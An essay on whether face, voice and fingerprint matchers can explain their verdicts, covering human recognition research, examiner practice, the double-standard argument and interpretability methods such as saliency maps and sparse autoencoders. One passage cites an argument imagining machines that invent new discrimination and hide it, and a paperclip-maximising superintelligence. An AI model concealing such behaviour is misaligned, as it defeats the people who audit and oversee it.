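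When an argument relies on likeness, Franklin recommends asking exactly what space the variation takes place in. For many of his examples, he finds no good answer. For instance, philosophers say one possible world is closer to ours than another, but nobody can measure the distance. A matcher has a definite space, with a distance between any two samples, but the directions in that space have no names.

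In his 2012 survey, Franklin recognised that numbers could represent continuous quantities, but he saw difficulties. Researchers kept slipping back into discrete shortcuts, and it was unclear where the numbers would come from or who would take responsibility for them. He also thought numbers were too precise for such vague matters, and called it ridiculous to equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability of 0.937. He thought only brains had solved the problem of calculating efficiently with the intuitive and imprecise, and he rated the prospects of putting genuine understanding into software "as close to zero as they were in 1950".

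Franklin's diagnosis has lasted better than his forecasts. DeepFace came close to human accuracy on a standard test only two years after he made them, and other software has since learned to reason in ordinary language about the kinds of cases he discussed. But he believed that artificial intelligence was stuck because its practitioners insisted on discrete symbols and rules, and face recognition did improve rapidly when engineers stopped naming features and let a network adjust millions of continuous quantities. The numbers whose source puzzled him now come from training data, so there is no expert to ask what they stand for.

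Continuity only partly explains why matchers cannot describe what they measured. Franklin's argument about the colours is in plain English that anybody can follow. "Very like" and "somewhat like" are discrete words for a continuous relation, and they work well enough. Courts also draw lines through continuous matters every day, as Franklin points out, and give reasons for where they draw them. A matcher could easily report that two faces are very alike around the eyes and only somewhat alike around the mouth if it had separate measurements of each. Putting those measurements into words would lose precision, but the larger problem is that training does not reward the network for keeping them separate.

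Franklin also asks how the strength of an argument depends on closeness, a question he calls "very much unsolved" even where the distances are known. For matchers, the likelihood ratio largely answers it within the range of samples that testers have tried. Any answer beyond that range is an extrapolation, and Franklin reports that mathematics and statistics offer little there except warnings. He quotes a numerical methods handbook's warning that a formula fitted to known data will typically "go berserk" well outside the range of those data.

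Face matchers behave similarly with pictures outside the capture envelope. A very poor picture can cause a false match as well as a missed one. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score against a picture of a different person. Turning the head away from the camera also raises both the false match rate and the miss rate. So a high score for a tiny, blurred face may reflect the picture's poor quality more than the person's identity.

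## Can people say how they recognise a face, voice or fingerprint?

Nagel points out that we can recognise a close friend at a glance, but can hardly produce a description that fits only that friend. A man explaining how he recognised his sister at an airport might mention her height, her curly hair and the way she smiles, but that description would also fit several other women in the arrivals hall. We also can't state the principles by which we tell faces apart, although the average adult can recognise roughly 5,000 of them, usually in less than a second.

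### Forty photographs of two women

Much of the skill of recognising a face is seeing that very different pictures show the same person. Nagel's main evidence for this is a card-sorting experiment in *Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011). The researchers downloaded 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities, printed them in grey on cards, and asked 20 British students to sort the cards into one pile per person. The students did not know the women, or how many people to expect. None of them made the correct two piles, and the number of piles ranged from 3 to 16, with a median of 7.5. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both celebrities sorted the same cards, almost all of them did it perfectly, and none made more than five piles.

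The British students very rarely put the two women in the same pile. In a matcher's terms, they made few false matches and many false non-matches. Jenkins and colleagues comment that it is easy to find differences between two photographs of a stranger and hard to find what they have in common. The researchers did not ask for reasons, but a student could presumably have given one, such as a narrower chin in one picture than in another. Anyone could have followed that reason, and it might have been true of the two pictures, but it would have supported the wrong conclusion, that they showed different women.

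Mike Burton, one of the experimenters, and other colleagues later repeated the task and told some people in advance how many identities the deck contained. Those people sorted the cards very accurately. So people who don't know the faces can see enough in the photographs to sort them, but they lack a sense of how much one face can vary. This is rather like having the threshold in the wrong place.

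People who know a face tolerate more variation in how it looks. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had students rate 12 photographs of each of 40 British celebrities for likeness, from 1 to 7. Every celebrity had good and bad likenesses, and celebrities known to more of the students got higher ratings from those who knew them. Photographs that met passport rules were rated slightly lower on average (3.9) than those that broke them (4.2). Most of us have similar opinions about photographs of our friends, and would struggle to justify them.

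Nagel's explanation is that the Dutch volunteers had learned how these two faces vary. A smile changes one person's face differently from another's, and there is no general rule for working out a person's profile from a front view. She pictures each familiar face as a region in a space with many dimensions. The region contains every view closer to that person's typical appearance than to anyone else's, and we recognise a friend when a new view falls inside the friend's region. She counts this as knowledge, even without a stated reason, because the viewer could not easily have been wrong. With slightly different light or a different expression, the view would still have fallen in the same region.

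Nagel also argues that introspection finds no principle here because of the kind of model the brain uses. She draws on a distinction made by the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues. An "ideal fit" model captures the data in a short law that people can write down and apply far beyond the cases that suggested it. A "direct fit" model takes in a very large number of examples and bases its output for each new case on the examples closest to it. An ideal-fit model of faces would need the laws of genetics, ageing and optics, and perhaps some sociology of make-up. Nagel thinks the brain uses direct fit, as FaceNet does. If she is right, there may be no short principle for us to report, however well we could observe our own minds.

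This depends on people resembling the networks, and some of the evidence for that comes from monkeys. Researchers raised three macaques whose human carers wore welders' masks, so that the animals saw no faces for their first months. At six months they had little or no activity in the patch of cortex that responds to faces in other macaques, and they did not prefer looking at faces. The face area therefore seems to need training, much as a network does. *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a review by O'Toole and Castillo, goes further and concludes that the high-level representation of a face cannot be understood as a set of interpretable features. For the brain, that conclusion still rests partly on an analogy with networks.

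People's ability to say how they recognise someone is also a matter of degree. Somebody who tells twins apart by a mole can say so. Nagel suggests that recognising voices has the same basic structure as recognising faces. People can sometimes report a conspicuous feature of a voice, such as a lisp, but they recognise most of their friends' voices without one.

### What happens when people try to describe a face

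In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used faces as his first example of what he called tacit knowledge, arguing that "we can know more than we can tell". He accepted that witnesses can communicate what they know about a face if they have the right equipment. Police had collections of pictured noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a fairly good likeness of a suspect. But Polanyi replied that witnesses still cannot tell us how they match the nose they remember with one in the collection.

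He thought that we rely on the features to attend to the face, and are aware of them mainly through what they contribute to the whole. Turning our attention to the parts can then spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers and gets stuck.

Psychologists have tested a related question, whether describing a face affects how well people recognise it later. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber while others did an unrelated task, and everyone tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Those who had described him did much worse. The finding entered the textbooks, but later experiments found smaller effects or none, and most had too few participants to settle the matter.

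Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) organised a replication in *Registered replication report*, using the original video and photographs and a plan that every laboratory registered beforehand. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. Because of a mistake in the plan, 31 laboratories had people write straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. To correct this, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again with the crossword before the writing, as in the original's main study. The order made a large difference to the results.

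The robber had always been among the photographs, so researchers couldn't tell whether writing a description had worsened witnesses' memory or made them more cautious about picking anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore added lineups without him in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. The table gives the share of people in each experiment who picked the robber when his photograph was included.

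| Experiment | When people wrote | Described the robber | Did another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooler and Engstler-Schooler | Soon after the video | 49% | 71% |
| Alogna and colleagues, 31 laboratories | Soon after the video | 51% | 55% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Soon after the video | 52% | 49% |
| Schooler and Engstler-Schooler | 20 minutes later | 39% | 64% |
| Alogna and colleagues, 22 laboratories | 20 minutes later | 38% | 54% |
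| Wilson and colleagues | 20 minutes later | 38% | 62% |

In the replication, describing the robber immediately reduced the share of people who picked him from the lineup by 4.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). Describing him after 20 minutes, just before the lineup, reduced it by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5). Some of this was caution, since people who had written a description also picked fewer innocent men from lineups without the robber. But those who wrote it after the delay were also worse at telling the robber from the other men. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is caution.

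*At a loss from words* suggests, in line with Polanyi, that a memory of something we have seen contains more than we can put into words, and that describing it may block our access to the rest. Wilson and colleagues favour a simpler explanation. They found that the late descriptions contained fewer words that distinguished the robber from the other men, but about the same number that fitted all of them. Witnesses who then relied on their own vague descriptions would naturally do badly.

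The researchers also gave each of 128 students who had not seen the video one of the descriptions and asked them to find the robber among the eight photographs. Students who read an immediate description succeeded 14 percent of the time, and those who read a late one succeeded 3 percent of the time. In a perfectly fair lineup, guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The task was hard because the men in a lineup are chosen to share the suspect's general appearance. But in the replication, over half of those who had seen the video and spent five minutes on countries and capitals could pick him out of the same eight faces, so the descriptions failed to convey most of what they knew about his face.

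*Why do words hurt* reports similar effects with voices. All these experiments concern memory, though. Someone who compares two photographs side by side can look again after describing them, and a vocabulary may well help with that task.

### Examiners' vocabularies

Professional examiners have vocabularies for describing faces, voices and fingerprints. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for professional face examiners, publishes a list of features to compare, from the hairline to scars. The list divides the ear into parts such as the outer rim, the inner ridge and the lobe. Forensic phoneticians listen to how a speaker pronounces particular vowels and consonants, and they measure pitch, speaking rate and the resonances of the vocal tract. They also note voice quality, such as breathiness or creak, and habits like saying "um". Fingerprint examiners look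 first at the overall pattern of the ridges and then at the minutiae. If the print is clear enough, they may also examine pores and the shapes of ridge edges.

Experience in comparing faces does not by itself teach people how to do it well. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* that officers did no better than students. Brief instruction can help, however. Alice Towler and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, told untrained people to concentrate on the features that expert examiners find most informative, which are the ears and marks such as scars and freckles. Six minutes of this training improved their accuracy by 6 percent, so the named features did affect their verdicts.

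It is harder to get two examiners to apply a vocabulary in the same way. For *A new atlas for the evaluation of facial features*, Stefanie Ritz-Timme and colleagues (2011) photographed 900 young men in Germany, Italy and Lithuania and defined 43 features, with pictures for comparison. Observers classified faces more consistently with the atlas than without it, but between 19 and 39 percent of their classifications still disagreed. Even at 19 percent, two descriptions of one face using ten independent features would match completely only about 12 percent of the time (0.81¹⁰).

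Voices present a similar problem. When Erica Gold and Peter French surveyed phoneticians in several countries for *International practices in forensic speaker comparison* (2011), the phoneticians most often ranked voice quality as the most useful feature. But Jody Kreiman and Bruce Gerratt found in *Validity of rating scale measures of voice quality* (1998) that listeners agreed well about extremely rough or breathy voices and poorly about those in between. Pitch and resonances are easier to agree about because a program can measure them.

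Fingerprint examiners can disagree even about minutiae, such as the points where ridges end. In *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (2016), Bradford Ulery and colleagues compared what 170 examiners marked in 22 pairs of prints each. Where the print was clear, 82 percent of examiners marked the typical point, but only 46 percent did in unclear areas. Two examiners could also mark the same number of points but choose quite different ones, so a finding that "twelve points agree" depends partly on who examined the prints.

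### Do the features come before the verdict?

An examiner's list of features is intelligible and often discriminating. It is faithful if those features led the examiner to the conclusion, but not if the examiner reached the conclusion first and then looked for features to support it. In the same project, Ulery and colleagues found that the number of agreeing minutiae an examiner marked was strongly associated with that examiner's own verdict. We would expect this if examiners count minutiae and then decide, but also if they look harder for minutiae once they are convinced.

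The examiners first marked the latent print, the one left at a scene, on its own, and could then revise their marks while comparing it with a print from a known finger. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (2015) reports that in 90.3 percent of identifications they added or deleted minutiae during the comparison. Many of these changes may be legitimate, because a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudge correctly. But the study also included one false identification, in which the examiner had added almost all of the agreeing minutiae during the comparison.

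The FBI made the same kind of error in 2004. After the train bombings in Madrid, a search with a fingerprint from a bag of detonators returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. FBI examiners identified the print as his, and he spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched it to an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that after finding as many as ten matching points, the examiners began to see others in the print from the bag because they had seen them in Mayfield's. The FBI afterwards had its examiners record what they saw in a latent print before looking at a suspect's. This rules out that the examiner copied the recorded points from the suspect's print, though it does not prove that those points caused the verdict.

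People can be sincerely wrong about their reasons even for simple choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained the choice anyway, and some cited things that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The experiment concerned taste rather than identity, where being wrong has consequences, but it is a reason to be cautious about fluent explanations of judgements about faces.

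### The double-standard argument

If people are this opaque, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue this about automated decisions in general, such as those on loans or bail, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people make decisions, we are satisfied if they tell us what they considered and how much weight they gave it. We do not ask what happened in their brains.
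2. What they tell us does not reveal the process that produced the decision, and may misdescribe it.
3. Machines can give explanations of the same kind, for example by stating which factors counted most or what change would have altered the result.
4. The amount of explanation we require should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So, without some special justification, we apply a double standard if we demand that machines also reveal their inner workings.

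Zerilli and colleagues allow for exceptions to their argument. For instance, they would accept stricter rules for machines that could become far more accurate and fair than people, since the rules might help the machines reach that level.

Johansson's switched photographs support the second premise. The third premise is weaker for matchers than for the decisions Zerilli and colleagues discuss. In one of their examples, a car insurer's program reports how much a driver's age, monthly mileage and trips at night affected the predicted chance of an accident. These factors already have names, but a face matcher starts from pixels and compares embeddings, so somebody must first find considerations in the embeddings that people can name.

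But the first premise doesn't describe recognition very well either. The man at the airport gave no reasons, and we accepted his verdict. Treating people and matchers equally might then mean accepting a matcher's score without any reasons, which would make the argument stronger than intended.

We don't treat all human recognition alike, and the law is wary when a stranger identifies someone in court. Since *R v Turnbull* in the 1970s, English judges have had to warn juries that a convincing witness may be mistaken, and that people sometimes misrecognise even close relatives and friends. The jury must consider how long the witness saw the person, at what distance and in what light, none of which requires the witness to explain how they recognise faces. For a matcher, the equivalents are the quality of the pictures, the size of the database and the error rate on similar pictures. An operator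 can report these without examining the network's internals, but nobody at the Peppermill seems to have asked for them.

### Where people and machines differ

Critics of the argument can point out that a lawyer can cross-examine a person. The lawyer can ask a witness who mentions the suspect's ears whether hair covered them, or have a fingerprint examiner show each point on an enlarged print. The answers may be rationalisations, but they commit the speaker to claims that others can check, whereas a score alone contains no such claims. But testers can run experiments on software that would not work on a witness. They can run a matcher again with the ears covered, as many times as necessary, and its earlier results will not affect later ones, as a witness's earlier answers might. This requires access to the software, which vendors often restrict.

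People also share concepts with their listeners. If an examiner says that a ridge forks, a second examiner can look for the fork and may not find one. Examiners who share a concept can still disagree about unclear prints, but they know what they disagree about. People can't dispute an individual number in an embedding in this way.

Hill makes a different objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that machines may be as transparent as people, but denies that this makes their opacity equally acceptable. He argues that the hidden processes in people evolved slowly and are fairly stable, uniform and safe, while those in machines change quickly and vary with the data and their makers' goals. His examples include a superintelligent machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do, and systems that invent new forms of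 discrimination and new ways to hide them.

The contrast is less sharp for face recognition. Jenkins and colleagues note that some people can hardly recognise faces while "super-recognisers" are exceptionally good at it, and even their ordinary students sorted the same deck into anywhere from 3 to 16 piles. Hill is right that we know roughly what confuses people, and that we might not foresee a matcher giving a high score to pictures of two different people because one picture is tiny. However, we can find such errors by testing, and we can run a matcher through millions of trials. His objection therefore justifies demanding more tests of machines at least as much as it justifies demanding more reasons.

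People also differ from matchers in responsibility, because a person can be dismissed or sued for a bad decision. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we use penalties to correct bad motives, which machines don't have. That answer seems incomplete, because penalties also give people a reason to check before they act, and somebody must answer to a person who was wrongly arrested. In Reno, Killinger sued Jager, the officer who arrested him. An officer who has to justify an arrest needs to be able to give reasons for it.

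Finally, one program may make the same mistake in thousands of places. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's decisions also bind a whole country, and that a wider impact simply means higher stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. But a second opinion from a copy of the same matcher is also worthless. Suppose two guards each wrongly accept one in ten pairs of lookalikes, and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong about one pair in a hundred. Two copies of a matcher with the same error rate will give each pair the same score, so they will both be wrong about one pair in ten. Real guards are not fully independent, since a striking resemblance may fool both of them, but a second guard usually catches some of the first one's mistakes. If twenty casinos had run the Peppermill's software with the same photograph of M.E., it would probably have mistaken Killinger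 for him in most of them.

A vendor can sometimes correct such a mistake everywhere with one update, which is impossible with guards, but somebody has to discover it first. A supreme court publishes its reasons, so lawyers in the next case can argue that they were wrong or don't apply to their client, but Killinger had no such reasons to argue against.

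## What can be extracted from a finished matcher?

Although the Peppermill's software gave no reasons, someone might have recovered them afterwards. Anyone who can run a matcher can alter a photograph and see how the score changes. Someone who also has access to the network can examine the numbers inside it. Neither approach requires retraining, so both could in principle work on matchers that casinos and police forces already use.

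### Covering parts of a face

Experiments with altered photographs usually produce a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of a sample that most affected the score. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, make these maps with a method called S-RISE, which needs nothing from the matcher except its scores. For a pair of photographs, it works as follows:

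1. A program generates 1,000 random masks. Each one leaves some soft-edged patches of a picture visible and darkens the rest.
2. The program puts the first mask over the first photograph, leaves the second photograph uncovered, and records the pair's similarity score. It then does the same with every other mask.
3. It multiplies each mask by its score and adds up the results: H = Σ sᵢMᵢ, where Mᵢ is a mask, sᵢ is its score and H is the map. Parts of the face that were visible when the score was high end up bright.
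4. It repeats the procedure with the masks over the second photograph, which gets a map of its own.

Suppose a face has only three parts, and each mask leaves two of them visible. The pair scores 0.8 with the eyes and nose visible, 0.7 with the eyes and mouth, and 0.3 with the nose and mouth. Adding the scores from the masks that leave each part visible gives 1.5 for the eyes (0.8 + 0.7), 1.1 for the nose and 1.0 for the mouth, so the eyes are brightest. Only the differences between these totals are meaningful, because most of the mouth's 1.0 comes from a mask that also left the eyes visible.

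Lu and Ebrahimi tried S-RISE on an ArcFace matcher. The saliency maps were brightest over the eyes when one person in the pair had covered their nose and mouth, and over the nose and mouth when sunglasses hid the eyes. For two strangers whom the matcher had wrongly accepted as the same person, the eyes and mouth were fairly bright.

A later version, CorrRISE, can also mark the parts that count against a match. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) hide roughly half of the picture with ten black squares at a time, then calculate how each pixel's visibility correlates with the score. They mark a pixel as similar if showing it tended to raise the score, and as dissimilar if showing it tended to lower the score. In matching pairs, the dissimilar parts were often hats and backgrounds.

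Lu and colleagues cover only one photograph at a time, because a matcher may wrongly match two strangers if both faces are covered. The matcher can respond to the black squares themselves, which weakens the whole approach, because a change in the score may come partly from the square and not just from what it hides.

### Do the maps mark the right places?

Maps can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test them. A deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those brightest on the map, and measures how quickly the matcher's verdict changes. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order. With S-RISE maps, Lu and Ebrahimi had to remove about 21 percent of the pixels before the score fell below the threshold, or add about 14 percent before it rose above it. With maps made from only ten masks instead of 1,000, the figures were 45 and 36 percent.

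Lu and colleagues used a similar test to compare nine methods. They hid more and more of the brightest pixels in a whole set of test photographs and averaged the matcher's accuracy across these stages. A good map makes accuracy drop sharply early on, so a lower average is better. Four of the methods could mark both similar and dissimilar parts.

| Method | Average accuracy while hiding similar parts of matching pairs | Average accuracy while hiding dissimilar parts of non-matching pairs |
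|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | 23.4% | 79.6% |
| xFace | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| FGGB | 25.7% | 45.0% |
| xSSAB | 27.0% | 48.1% |

CorrRISE was the best of all nine at finding similar parts but the worst of these four at finding dissimilar ones. The deletion test may also favour CorrRISE and xFace on similar parts, because both build their maps by covering bits of the face, and the test also involves covering bits of the face. FGGB and xSSAB instead trace the score back through the layers of the network.

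The methods also disagree about individual faces. For one search result, CorrRISE and xFace marked the nose and beard, FGGB marked the nose, and xSSAB marked the eyebrows. All of these parts may have contributed to the score, but someone who saw only one map would get an impression of the matcher that depended on which method produced it.

Such maps are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, created faces for which they did know it. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and defined eight regions, such as the nose, the mouth, the eyebrows and the left half of the face. A program then made eight copies of each photograph, erasing a different region in each copy and painting in a plausible replacement. This produced 4,488 pictures of lookalikes who differ from the original person in one region only. If a matcher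 can tell a person from such a lookalike, it must be using something in the altered region.

In Williford and colleagues' "inpainting game", a map-making method receives two photographs of the same person and a copy of the second that has been altered to show a lookalike. It has to mark the parts of the first photograph that fit the real person better than the lookalike. The researchers then replace the marked pixels, starting with the brightest on the map, with pixels from an altered copy of the first photograph, which the method was not given. If the method has marked the right pixels, the matcher soon identifies the blended face as the lookalike. Marking pixels outside the altered region counts as a false alarm.

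Most of the alterations were too slight for the matchers to detect. Asking what a matcher used to tell a person from a lookalike only makes sense if it could tell them apart, so Williford and colleagues kept only the sets of three in which the matcher being tested could do so. For one large network, this left 543 of 3,648 sets.

On that network, the best method was DISE, which blurs small patches of the face and concentrates on areas that are likely to matter. Its maps turned the person into the lookalike in 44 percent of cases when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of the unaltered pixels, and in 82 percent when the limit was 5 percent. Another new method, subtree EBP, starts from the neurons that most affect the comparison and traces their activity back to the picture. Its success rates were 27 and 79 percent. Three older methods had rates of 13 to 17 percent at the stricter limit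 and 45 to 63 percent at the looser one. The better maps therefore find the right region in most cases if false alarms of up to 5 percent are allowed.

Subtree EBP did especially poorly on eyebrows, succeeding in 6.5 percent of cases at the strict limit, against 72 percent for DISE. Williford and colleagues explain that the method cannot divide a face more finely than the network does, and this network did not represent eyebrows separately from eyes. A matcher may therefore lack even distinctions that people find basic, such as the one between eyebrow and eye.

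They also explain why the game needs a lookalike. A map that compares only two pictures nearly always highlights the area around the eyes and nose. Such a map may be faithful, but if it is true of almost every pair, it does little to distinguish one pair from another. With a lookalike, the map has to show why the matcher preferred one candidate to another, which a detective with a list of fifty similar faces would also want to know. But the game tests this only on lookalikes who differ in one place, and Williford and colleagues acknowledge that real lookalikes differ subtly and seldom in just one feature.

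### Where, but not what

If the Peppermill's software had shown Jager a map on which both men's noses were bright, he could have concluded that covering the noses would lower the score. But covering a nose removes its width, the shape of the nostrils, the texture of the skin and the shadow from a ceiling lamp all at once, so he could not have told which of these the matcher had responded to.

Killinger's reply would depend on whether the reason was the width or the shadow. He could dispute the width with a ruler and the shadow with a photograph taken in another room. The map shows nothing that specific for him to dispute.

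When a nose is bright on the map, most people will probably assume that its shape affected the match, which may be wrong. Williford and colleagues mention a study by Xu and others, *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, which concluded that texture affects this kind of matching much more than shape does. If so, a reader who takes the map to mean "they have the same nose" has added the most important part of that claim themselves.

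To find out which property of the nose mattered, an experimenter must change one property at a time, for example by widening the nose without altering the skin. A large drop in the score would then support the claim that width mattered. But the experimenter has to think of testing width first, and it would help to know whether the matcher records anything like width.

### Looking for attributes in an embedding

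A researcher can find the direction in an embedding that corresponds to a familiar attribute, such as a moustache, without changing the matcher. They collect the embeddings of many photographs that people have labelled as showing a moustache or not, then train a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of each embedding's numbers.

Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues, in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, did this for 47 attributes with embeddings of 512 numbers. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen photograph with the attribute gets a higher prediction than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With embeddings from AdaFace, a successor of ArcFace, the classifiers scored 0.91 for moustaches, 0.87 for baldness and for round faces, 0.80 for old age, 0.76 for brown eyes and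 0.75 for sex. The researchers report scores for 20 of the 47 attributes, leaving out big noses and pointy noses.

With embeddings from SwinFace, the scores were between 0.98 and 1 for all 20. But SwinFace's designers had also trained it to recognise attributes and expressions, so it is less surprising that its embeddings contain information about them. Manojlovska and colleagues infer that AdaFace discards much of this information. That may be right, but a low score could also mean that the classifier failed to extract information that was there.

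AdaFace's embeddings also gave 0.82 for smiling and 0.83 for wearing a hat. Both can change between photos of the same person, so the embeddings evidently retain some information that is of little use for identifying people. Finding an attribute in the embeddings therefore does not show that the matcher relies on it.

A statement about two photographs can be true and readable from their embeddings, yet practically irrelevant to the match. Photographs A and B from the earlier sections have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and score 0.96. Suppose each embedding had a third number, which is 0.01 if the person is smiling and −0.01 if not. A classifier could detect smiles perfectly from that number, but two smiles would add only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score.

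A classifier may also succeed by detecting a correlated trait instead. For AdaFace, the score for wearing lipstick was 0.76, almost the same as the score for sex. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the embeddings record lipstick or the classifier mostly detects women, who wear it more often.

An experimenter can test this by removing the lipstick from a photograph, or the supposed lipstick direction from the embedding, and measuring how much a pair's score changes. In the smile example, setting the third number to zero changes the score by only 0.0001, so that number has almost no effect on it. Real interventions are harder to interpret, because editing a mouth may change more than its colour, and removing a direction removes everything else that varies along it.

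### Splitting an embedding into features

A classifier can find only the attributes that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for candidate features without such a list. It is a small network that turns an embedding x into a much longer list z, consisting mostly of zeros, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from it:

z = [Wx + b]₊

x̂ = Dz + c

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The plus sign again means that negative values count as zero. The first term of the loss measures how much the rebuilt embedding x̂ differs from the original. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of z, at a rate set by λ. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the total small. Each column of D is a direction in the embedding, and the autoencoder's designers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature.

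Suppose training has produced three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could build A from 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second, with a penalty of 1.4λ, but using the third direction alone lowers the penalty to λ. For B, the lowest penalty comes from combining 0.75 of the third direction with 0.35 of the first. The score of A and B, 0.96, is then the sum of 0.75 from the third direction and 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 from the first. If the third direction stands for heavy brows, as in the earlier example, brows account for most of the match. Rotating all the embeddings would rotate the three directions with them and leave both contributions unchanged, so the method can work even though the individual numbers have no fixed meaning.

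That would be a very good explanation if the third direction stood for heavy brows. But the autoencoder supplies only the direction, and a person has to look at the photographs that score highest on it and guess what they have in common. The guess could be wrong, because a dozen heavy-browed faces might also all be frowning or lit from above, and the direction might stand for that instead.

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, where they have found features for things as abstract as sadness and sycophancy. Manojlovska and colleagues note that research into the insides of networks has generally neglected images. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that autoencoders also found features in untrained language models, and that these scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability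 as features from trained models. A feature that is easy to name therefore isn't necessarily something the network has learned.

### How strongly a neuron favours a proposition

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, also look inside a network, but start from a philosophical theory of what a reason is. On this theory, a reason favours a proposition with a certain strength, several reasons can add up or cancel out, and one reason can favour several propositions. They propose treating a neuron's activity as a reason in this sense.

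Their method first runs the network on a set of samples, such as 1,024 pictures of handwritten digits, and records how active the neuron is for each one. These activations form the neuron's "reasons vector". To find out how strongly the neuron favours a proposition such as "this is a 3", the method compares the odds of the proposition before and after taking the neuron into account:

Strength = ½ ln (odds after ÷ odds before)

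Before, every sample counts equally. After, each sample counts in proportion to e raised to the power of the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has activations 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four pictures, of which the first two show a 3. The initial odds of a 3 are 2 to 2, or 1. Weighting each picture by e raised to its activation gives the two 3s a total of e² + e¹ = 10.1 and the other two a total of 1 + 1 = 2, so the new odds are about 5. The strength is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old, or 0.81. This ratio has the same form as a likelihood ratio. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention a neuron that favours "this is a 3" with strength 2.36, which corresponds to a ratio of about 112.

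But this strength is not yet a likelihood ratio in the sense that matters to a court, because it depends on how the network scales its activations as well as on the evidence. In many networks, an engineer could double a hidden neuron's activations and halve the weights that the next layer gives them without changing any verdict. In the example, doubling the activations raises the strength from 0.81 to about 1.7.

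Hornischer and Leitgeb do test their interpretations by intervention. In a network that reads digits, they took a picture of, say, a 7, found the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly disfavoured "this is a 7", and reversed and exaggerated their activations. For every digit except 1, this made the network give a wrong answer every time. A crude disturbance might do the same, so their harder test is more informative. They changed 20 neurons to make the network report a particular digit that was not in the picture, and this worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

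The results were stronger in a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the 896 numbers in its last layer reversed 97.9 percent of its correct "positive" verdicts, and a similar change reversed 98.6 percent of its correct "negative" ones. This is much better evidence than a classifier's score because it shows that the verdicts depended on those numbers.

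Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on digits and film reviews, which have labels that everyone understands, but not on faces. For a face matcher, one could ask how strongly a neuron supports "the nose is wide" and how strongly it supports "these are the same person". Someone would still have to choose features such as nose width and label the photographs for them.

### A fingerprint cue that people could name

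In one case, researchers managed to put what a matcher had learned into a short sentence. Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, trained a network on the unusual task of telling whether prints from two different fingers belonged to one person. They used triplets as FaceNet does, except that the anchor and the positive came from different fingers, and from different scanning sessions so that the network could not succeed by recognising the scanner. The real training prints came from 927 people.

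The network could do the task for every combination of fingers, even across hands, but its accuracy on a single pair peaked at 77 percent, according to *Are fingerprints unique?* (Prisco, 2024). To find out how the network did it, Guo and colleagues made reduced versions of the prints that each kept only one feature: the black-and-white pattern of the ridges, their direction at each point, their density, or the minutiae. They then trained and tested a network on each version separately.

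Ridge direction alone worked almost as well as the full prints, while minutiae were barely better than guessing. Guo and colleagues suggest that minutiae are specific to a single finger, so they are excellent for identifying that finger but useless for linking it to another. Saliency maps of the original network were consistent with the ridge-direction result, with bright areas where the ridges change direction rapidly. Guo said on Science Friday that the similarity between fingers comes mostly from the angles of the ridges near the centre of the print.

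Anybody can understand that sentence, and an examiner could check it on two prints. It is also fairly well supported, because two kinds of evidence agree, though neither would have been enough alone. The maps show where the network responded but not what it responded to. The reduced prints show that ridge direction is sufficient, but this result came from a separate network trained only on ridge directions, so it doesn't prove that the original network used them.

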